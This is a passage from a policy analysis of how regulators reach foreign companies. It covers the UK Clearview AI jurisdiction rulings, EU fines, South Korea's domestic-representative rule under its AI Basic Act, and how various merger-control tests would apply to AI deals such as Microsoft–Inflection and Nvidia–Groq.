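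Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest court for such cases, overturned the decision. The tribunal accepted a territorial link because Clearview's work was related to its clients' monitoring of people in the UK. But the GDPR excludes some activities, including those outside the scope of EU law. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), all of Clearview's clients were police and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, or their contractors. The tribunal reasoned that the activities of foreign states, and Clearview's work supporting them, fell outside the GDPR.

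Under this reasoning, a company could have built a searchable file on every person in the UK without having to follow British data law, as long as it sold access only to foreign governments.

### The Upper Tribunal's reversal

The ICO appealed, with support from the campaign group Privacy International. On 6 October 2025, three Upper Tribunal judges ruled in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* that the ICO did have jurisdiction.

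The judges read the exclusion that had protected Clearview as covering matters that EU member states had kept for themselves, such as their own national security, but not a private company's work for foreign governments.

Clearview had also argued that a British regulator should not interfere with the sovereign acts of other states. According to a summary by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, the tribunal answered that immunity protects people who exercise a state's authority and does not cover commercial activities. Clearview's argument has some basis, because deleting British faces would make its product less useful to an American police force. But many companies supply foreign governments, and a factory that sells boots to a foreign army still has to follow local safety law.

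The remaining reason has wider consequences because it defines monitoring. Clearview described its role as passive, since it gathers pictures and only its clients investigate anyone. According to a summary by the law firm EM Law (2025), the tribunal held that automated collection, sorting and storage can amount to monitoring if the purpose is to profile or identify people. It also held that a company can fall under the law by compiling data that others need for their monitoring.

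An AI developer that copies European web pages to train a language model collects personal data in much the same way, but it does not normally intend to identify anyone. The ruling therefore probably doesn't bring it under the monitoring test. If the developer also offers no service in Europe and has no establishment there, the GDPR may not apply to its training data.

The Upper Tribunal decided only on jurisdiction in the Clearview AI case, although Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* describes the fine as restored. The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken the law and what the penalty should be. On 19 December 2025 it also gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal. The ICO had by then spent more than three years establishing that it could act, and had collected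 nothing.

### The fines in the EU

Four authorities in the EU have fined Clearview:

| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million if it did not comply |

Clearview's fines so far total about €96 million, and it is not known to have paid any of them. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities. Clearview did not contest the Dutch decision in time and so lost the right to appeal it. Its chief legal officer called that decision unlawful and unenforceable, though it may be lawful and still unenforceable.

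### Jurisdiction and enforcement are separate questions

A law can apply to a company because of what the company does, but an authority's ability to enforce an order depends on what the company has, or wants, in the authority's country. European authorities have strong legal arguments that their laws apply to providers with no local office, although courts have tested these arguments thoroughly only in the British Clearview case. The authorities have had little success enforcing their orders, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines and China has no arrangement to collect European ones.

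Clearview's conduct was no worse in Illinois than in Europe, but it had more reason to settle there because it is based in the US and an American court could seize its assets. An Illinois law forbids companies from collecting people's facial data without consent, and Clearview settled two lawsuits under it. In the first settlement, in 2022, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the US. In the second, which a judge approved in 2025, it promised the people in its database a 23 percent stake in the company because it could not afford a large cash payment.

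An authority that cannot reach a company can look for someone else it can reach. Berlin tried the app stores, Italy tried internet providers, and the US government limited itself to its own agencies. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and noyb's criminal complaint also aims to hold them liable. A director who wants to travel to Europe has something to lose even if the company doesn't. Each route needs its own legal basis, which was missing for the Italian internet providers and disputed for the app stores.

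A company may also comply voluntarily, as DeepSeek did in Korea and, on the narrower question of warnings, in Italy. In both cases it could keep offering its service after making relatively inexpensive changes.

Even an order that regulators cannot currently enforce gives a European police force or business a reason not to become a customer, and regulators could enforce it if the company later opened an office in Europe or found a European buyer. But it does little for the people whose data the company already has.

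### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country to deal with the authorities. Parliament passed it in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's sudden success, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The country's privacy law already contained a similar rule.

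A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

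The company must report the representative's appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The representative submits the results of the safety measures that the act requires for the most powerful models. It also handles the procedure for confirming whether a system is "high-impact", the Korean term for AI in sensitive uses such as health care or hiring. If the representative breaches these duties, the law treats the violation as the company's own.

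That goes further than the GDPR, under which authorities can contact the representative but generally cannot hold it liable for the company's violations. Korean regulators also no longer have to start a case by arguing that a letter to Hangzhou counts as proper notice.

The rule's weak point is its penalty. A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is trivial for OpenAI, and a company that ignored European fines of €20 million has little reason to fear it. The rule will work mainly with companies that want to stay on good terms with the Korean government, many of which would have answered its inquiries anyway.

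A free chatbot with 900,000 Korean users a day and almost no revenue does not need a representative, and neither does a small developer that sells AI services worth $5 million a year worldwide, even if all its customers are Korean. The rest of the act can still apply to such companies, but the ministry would have to deal with them abroad.

There is also a timing gap, because every threshold uses figures from the previous year. DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025 and was under investigation in several countries before the end of the month. If the act had been in force, the app's users that winter would not have counted, because the next measurement period ran from October to December. DeepSeek would have needed a representative in January 2025 only if its 2024 revenue was already high enough, and outsiders could not have checked this because the company publishes no accounts.

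Korea's lowest revenue threshold, $7 million from AI services, covers some companies that American laws miss. The hypothetical New York laboratory with $20 million in revenue is above that threshold if the money comes from AI services, but far below the $500 million at which the main duties in California and New York begin. It would need a representative in Korea only if it also affected the Korean market or Korean users, so it would not need one if it kept its model in-house and sold nothing there.

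## Which remedy would have caught which deal

Legislators tend to write a new merger rule with the last missed deal in mind. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp led Germany to count the purchase price when deciding whether it can review a deal, and Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection led the German government to propose counting future activity too. A harder test is to apply each rule to all the deals, including those its drafters didn't consider.

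### Five deals under seven rules

"Yes" in the table means that an authority could have reviewed the deal, not that it would have found harm. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on facts the companies have not published. The call-in column uses Italy's law as its model, and the referral column assumes that the Commission wins Nvidia's court case.

| Deal | Turnover tests | German value threshold today | German value threshold under the bill | Call-in power | Call-in plus Article 22 referral | UK share of supply test | US challenge without notice |
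|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 2024 | No | No | Unclear* | Yes (Brazil did) | Probably | Yes (the CMA did) | Untested |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2021 | No | No | Unclear* | No | No | No | Possible |
| Run:ai, 2024 | No | Apparently not* | Probably* | Yes (Italy did) | Yes (the Commission did) | Unclear* | Yes |
| Groq, 2025 | Probably not* | Unclear* | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably* | Untested |
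| Manus, 2025 | No | Unclear* | Probably | Possible* | Possible* | Unclear* | Yes |

Turnover tests would have caught almost none of these deals. Inflection had earned nothing, Run:ai's revenue was negligible, OpenAI had barely begun to charge for access by 2021, and Manus's 2024 accounts cover a period before it launched its agent. Groq did sell chips and computing time, but it has not published its European sales, so it is unclear whether it would have met a European threshold.

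The deals were priced high enough to meet the present German threshold, but too little activity in Germany was an obstacle. The Federal Cartel Office found that Inflection had too little activity there and that OpenAI had no substantial activity there before 2023. Nvidia told the EU court that Run:ai met no member state's thresholds, which implies too little German activity, though outsiders cannot check its customer list. The Groq and Manus deals came after the Federal Court of Justice had ruled, in the Kustomer case, that activity is insufficient only if it is marginal, so a modest number of German users might have been enough to meet the threshold.

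The bill would make the Groq and Manus deals much easier to review. Nvidia presented a processor with Groq's technology within twelve weeks of the deal, and Manus sold its agent worldwide. Run:ai's software was also a finished product that Nvidia could offer to its own customers, so a forecast of German sales seems reasonable, but it would depend on the companies' plans. The answer for Inflection depends on what its team was going to build at Microsoft. OpenAI is the hardest case, because a two-year forecast made at the first investment, in 2019, would have ended before ChatGPT's release. A forecast made at the second, in March 2021, would just have covered it, but the office would have had to foresee ChatGPT. And if Microsoft already had its influence in 2019, the 2021 payment may not have been a new concentration.

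Of the European rules, a call-in power like Italy's works best. It depends on the buyer's size, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta are all large enough. The target needs no Italian sales. To review Nvidia's deal with Groq, the Italian authority would have had to accept that a licence combined with hiring is a concentration, as three European authorities did for Inflection. It could easily have argued that the deal posed a risk to competition, given Nvidia's position in AI chips. Its six months to call in that deal ran out by about the end of July 2026. For Manus, the authority would have needed to show a concrete risk in Italy, and Manus's Italian user numbers are not public. The power would not have covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, because Italian law, like EU law, requires a change of control, and the Commission found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

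A referral changes who reviews a deal, so the referral column nearly repeats the one before it. In 2024 the Commission thought the Inflection deal met the extra conditions of Article 22. Member states withdrew their seven requests after the Illumina judgment, but a request from a state that had called in the deal might still have been valid.

In the UK, the CMA used the share of supply test on Inflection. It could not have used the test on OpenAI, which sold nothing in the UK when Microsoft gained its influence. Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete, so the CMA would have needed a broad category in which both already had British sales, such as software for managing AI computing. The test fits Groq more easily, since Nvidia dominates AI chips and any British sales by Groq would have provided the required increase in share. For Manus, the test depends on whether Meta and Manus together had 25 percent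 of some category of AI assistant. The newer hybrid test, which requires no increase in share, would probably have covered both 2025 deals, Groq and Manus.

American agencies can sue over a share purchase of any size, including the purchases of Run:ai and Manus. They can sue over the Inflection and Groq deals only if a non-exclusive licence and a hired team count as assets, which no court has decided. Microsoft received a capped claim on OpenAI's profits and a licence instead of ordinary shares, so a court would first have to classify the claim and the licence.

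### Notice, certainty and timing

Turnover and value thresholds require companies to notify the authority before a deal closes. Under the other rules, the authority has to notice the deal on its own, which was easy for these five because they were large and public. Smaller deals are harder to notice, which makes the power to challenge unfiled deals a weak substitute for a filing requirement. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) found that after the US raised its filing threshold in 2001, investigations fell to almost zero among the newly exempt deals and mergers between competitors rose sharply, although the agencies could still sue.

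The rules that miss the most AI deals are also the most predictable. Under the German value threshold, a buyer can usually calculate the price but has to estimate the target's activity in Germany, and under the bill it would have to forecast that activity. Call-in powers are the least predictable. Denmark's authority has 15 working days to call in a deal, starting only once it has enough information to judge the risk. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Predictably Uncertain*, a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, companies that want certainty have in practice to submit something close to a normal notification. The Danish authority expected to use the power once or twice a year, but it will have to look at far more deals.

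Companies can restructure a deal to stay below a fixed threshold. Vanderlande first notified the German authority of its planned purchase of Siemens Logistics. Weil recounts that after the authority objected, the companies restructured the deal so that it no longer needed a German filing, then closed most of it.

Timing matters more for AI than for most industries because a team that has moved cannot easily move back. Companies that must notify a deal must also wait for clearance before closing it. A call-in can come before closing, as with Run:ai, or long afterwards, as in Brazil. American lawsuits over unfiled deals also usually come after closing. But a duty to wait is hard to apply to hiring. Morais Leitão's *From killer acquisitions to acqui-hires* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the Inflection case, asks whether engineers' new jobs would then depend on clearance, which no authority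 has yet answered, and notes that a company that hires too early could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its group's turnover.

### Towercast: treating a takeover as an abuse

Towercast, a French company that transmits broadcast signals, complained about its dominant rival TDF's 2016 purchase of a smaller competitor, Itas. The deal met no notification threshold, so the complaint relied on Article 102, the EU treaty's ban on abuse of dominance. The Court of Justice accepted that route in March 2023, but the standard is demanding. The authority must show that only companies whose behaviour depends on the dominant one would remain in the market, not just that the takeover made the dominant company stronger.

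Only two of the five deals, both Nvidia's, are plausible candidates for Article 102, which applies to abuse by dominant companies. Microsoft had a small share of chatbots when it hired Inflection's team, and Meta was not a leading supplier of AI agents. Article 102 suits the Groq deal better than merger law in one respect, because it covers conduct of any legal form. In 1990, an EU court held in a case about the packaging company Tetra Pak that a dominant company can abuse its position by acquiring an exclusive licence. But Groq's licence is not exclusive, and AMD and Google hardly need Nvidia's permission to compete.

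Authorities are using the doctrine more. The Netherlands removed a rule that had stopped its authority from applying Article 102 to mergers, with effect from September 2025, and the authority was already investigating the cash-transport company Brink's over a purchase. Belgium went further in January 2025 and used the rules on anticompetitive agreements against a planned merger of two flour suppliers, which the companies then abandoned. The case closest to a killer acquisition is the Commission's 2024 investigation into whether the animal-health company Zoetis had acquired a rival medicine at a late stage of development and ended the project to protect its own product. Weil found no further announcement more than two years later, and an AI model could go through several generations in that time.

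### Advance notice from the largest platforms

Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to report their planned digital takeovers to the Commission, whether or not any authority could review them. A gatekeeper has to state the price, the companies' turnover, the reasons for the deal and the member states affected. The article does not extend any authority's jurisdiction, but national authorities may use this information to request a referral. The Commission publishes a list of the acquisitions every year.

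Article 14 clearly applied to only one of the five deals, Manus. Nvidia is not a gatekeeper. Microsoft is, but it denied that its Inflection deal was a merger, and gatekeepers initially decide for themselves whether they have a concentration to report. The OpenAI investments predated the law and were not concentrations under EU rules. A 2024 Court of Justice ruling also made the notices less useful, because a state without jurisdiction can no longer do much with them. In countries with a call-in power, the notices still let regulators learn of deals in time.

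In November 2025 Germany's competition authority ordered the waste company Remondis to notify all future mergers in its sector, even those below the thresholds, the first order of this kind. That power covers only targets that earn most of their revenue in Germany, so it would not cover the purchase of a laboratory in San Francisco. France has considered a broader version that would require gatekeepers and companies with an earlier prohibition or conditional clearance to notify more of their deals.

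The OECD's recommendation on merger review, first adopted in 2005, says member countries should review only mergers with an appropriate nexus to their jurisdiction, use clear and objective criteria for notification, and coordinate when several of them review the same deal. It gives no authority a new power. A call-in law can meet the first standard by requiring a local effect, but the second is harder to meet.

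### Why the EU has no value threshold

An EU-wide value threshold would put large deals before one authority without a member state having to ask. In the September 2020 speech that announced the new policy on Article 22, Margrethe Vestager said the Commission was not proposing one because a change in the law did not seem proportionate. Only a handful of mergers a year, she said, could seriously affect competition and yet escape the existing thresholds, and it would be hard to design a test that caught them without also bringing in many irrelevant filings.

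Her argument was reasonable while the Commission expected to pick out that handful through referrals, but the Illumina judgment removed much of that option. At the end of her term, Vestager herself mentioned a value threshold as a possible reform, and in October 2024 a senior Commission official suggested that the EU might need an entirely new tool. But *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* (Arslan and Loupa, 2026) lists no reform that would change the thresholds.

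Politics is a large part of the explanation. Financier Worldwide's *Merger control and the rise of national call-in powers in the EU* (2025), by competition lawyer Laurence Bary, points out that amending the Merger Regulation would take the agreement of all 27 member states. The Council can revise the alternative turnover test by qualified majority, but that procedure probably would not allow a test based on price.

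With Germany's value threshold of €400 million, four of the five deals would be large enough, and the dispute would move to their activity in the EU. A €1 billion threshold would exclude Inflection and Run:ai, which each cost roughly €600 million to €650 million. The OpenAI deal would escape review whatever the figure, because a value threshold would not remove the requirement of lasting control.

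### How often reviews find harm

The Commission received 384 merger notifications in 2025, prohibited no merger and cleared 97 percent of cases without remedies, according to Arslan and Loupa. Authorities have intervened more often in reviews they chose to open. Three of Italy's ten call-ins ended in remedies or abandonment. Lithuania intervened in three of the four cases that DLA Piper's survey describes, including a 2014 merger of classified-advertising websites that it prohibited two years after completion. The two Article 22 cases that Arslan and Loupa report for 2025, on drinks distribution in Luxembourg and Universal Music's purchase of the music company Downtown, both ended with structural remedies, meaning the sale of part of a business.

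These figures compare deals that authorities already suspected with every deal above a certain size, so they are little help in estimating how many harmful deals go unreviewed. They do suggest that authorities choose their targets fairly well. The record for AI start-ups gives less support for wider powers. The UK and Brazil reviewed Inflection, the Commission reviewed Run:ai, and all three authorities cleared the deals unconditionally.

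*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimated that in 5.3 to 7.4 percent of acquisitions involving drug projects, the buyer ended the project to protect its own product. These deals clustered just below the US filing threshold, which is hard to explain unless some buyers were avoiding review. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) found only one potential killer acquisition among 175 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. Buyers often dropped the start-up's product, but mostly because they wanted its technology or staff. Inflection fits this pattern, and a rule designed around discontinued products would miss the main reason AI companies buy one another.

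The effect on investment is also disputed. *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2017) found that venture capital rises after takeovers become more common and falls after American states pass laws that hinder them. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) found that after large purchases by Facebook and Google, investment fell in start-ups similar to the ones they bought. Both findings can be true, since investors like the prospect of a sale but may avoid a field that a very large company has just entered. Neither study measured the effect of a duty to notify, which is a far smaller obstacle to a deal than a ban.

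The direct cost of notifying is small. Germany's federal government estimates that an in-depth review takes 640 hours of a company's time and €200,000 in legal fees, but hardly any deal caught by its value threshold should need one. It expects the threshold to catch 32 deals a year, worth at least €12.8 billion in total. If none needed an in-depth review, its estimates of time, legal fees and official charges would put the companies' combined cost below €300,000. Wolters Kluwer's *Germany's 12th GWB Amendment*, a critical commentary on the June draft, argues that the government has badly underestimated legal fees. Even ten times the estimated total would be about 0.02 percent of the deals' combined price. Delay and uncertainty are more serious burdens, but nobody has measured them well.

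### The business objection and the authorities' reply

Bary objects that companies can no longer tell when a deal is safe from review. They have to write the risk of a call-in into their contracts, allow time for it and perhaps offer remedies they never planned. National authorities are not required to refer a called-in deal to the European Commission, so several may review it and reach different results. She adds that governments presented these powers as a response to killer acquisitions in innovative sectors, but authorities have used them mostly on local deals in traditional industries.

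The last point is correct on the record so far. Parallel reviews are also a real risk, as Vanderlande found when the Commission refused its case and left Spain and Portugal to continue separately. But Bary compares call-ins with a certainty that dominant buyers had already lost. Since Towercast, they have had no guarantee that an unreported deal is safe from challenge.

German critics make a similar complaint about the bill's forecast. The Wolters Kluwer commentary contrasts it with Austria's rule, under which a target with less than €1 million of domestic turnover does not normally trigger a filing. But Bitkom's *Verfahrensvereinfachungen und -beschleunigungen im Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a lobbying entry from the digital industry association, also asks for no gaps in protection in digital markets.

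Martijn Snoep, who chairs the Dutch authority, has argued for years that a call-in power is less burdensome because it adds no paperwork for harmless mergers. He would reduce the uncertainty by letting companies notify voluntarily and giving the authority little time to decide. This is a good answer if the companies control when that period starts, which they do not under the Danish rule. A call-in power with a short deadline that runs from the day a company submits a two-page notice would answer most of Bary's objection and would still have covered four of the five deals.

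### Equivalents for AI models

Several of these remedies resemble tests in AI laws. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York misses young companies, just as turnover tests for mergers do. Training compute works more like the price of a deal, since it measures what a company has invested before it sells anything. The EU requires providers to report a model once they know that its training will pass 10^25 operations. This relies on a forecast, as the German bill does, but a much easier one, because a developer plans its training runs, whereas a buyer can only guess at a start-up's future German users.

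The Commission's power to classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk resembles a call-in, except that it does not reach models with no link to the EU market. The summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California resemble Article 14, because they inform the state without giving it the power to stop anything. Italy's use of data protection and consumer law against DeepSeek is somewhat like Towercast, because an authority used a general law where no special one applied.

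The AI laws in the EU, California and New York lack other parts of merger control. None makes a developer wait for clearance before using a new model internally, as a buyer must before closing a notified deal. None contains a general prohibition like the American ban on anticompetitive mergers, which applies to deals of any size and lets the government sue years later. They also have no equivalent of Article 22. If a laboratory in San Francisco keeps a model in-house and France considers it dangerous, the French government has no procedure for asking California to examine it.
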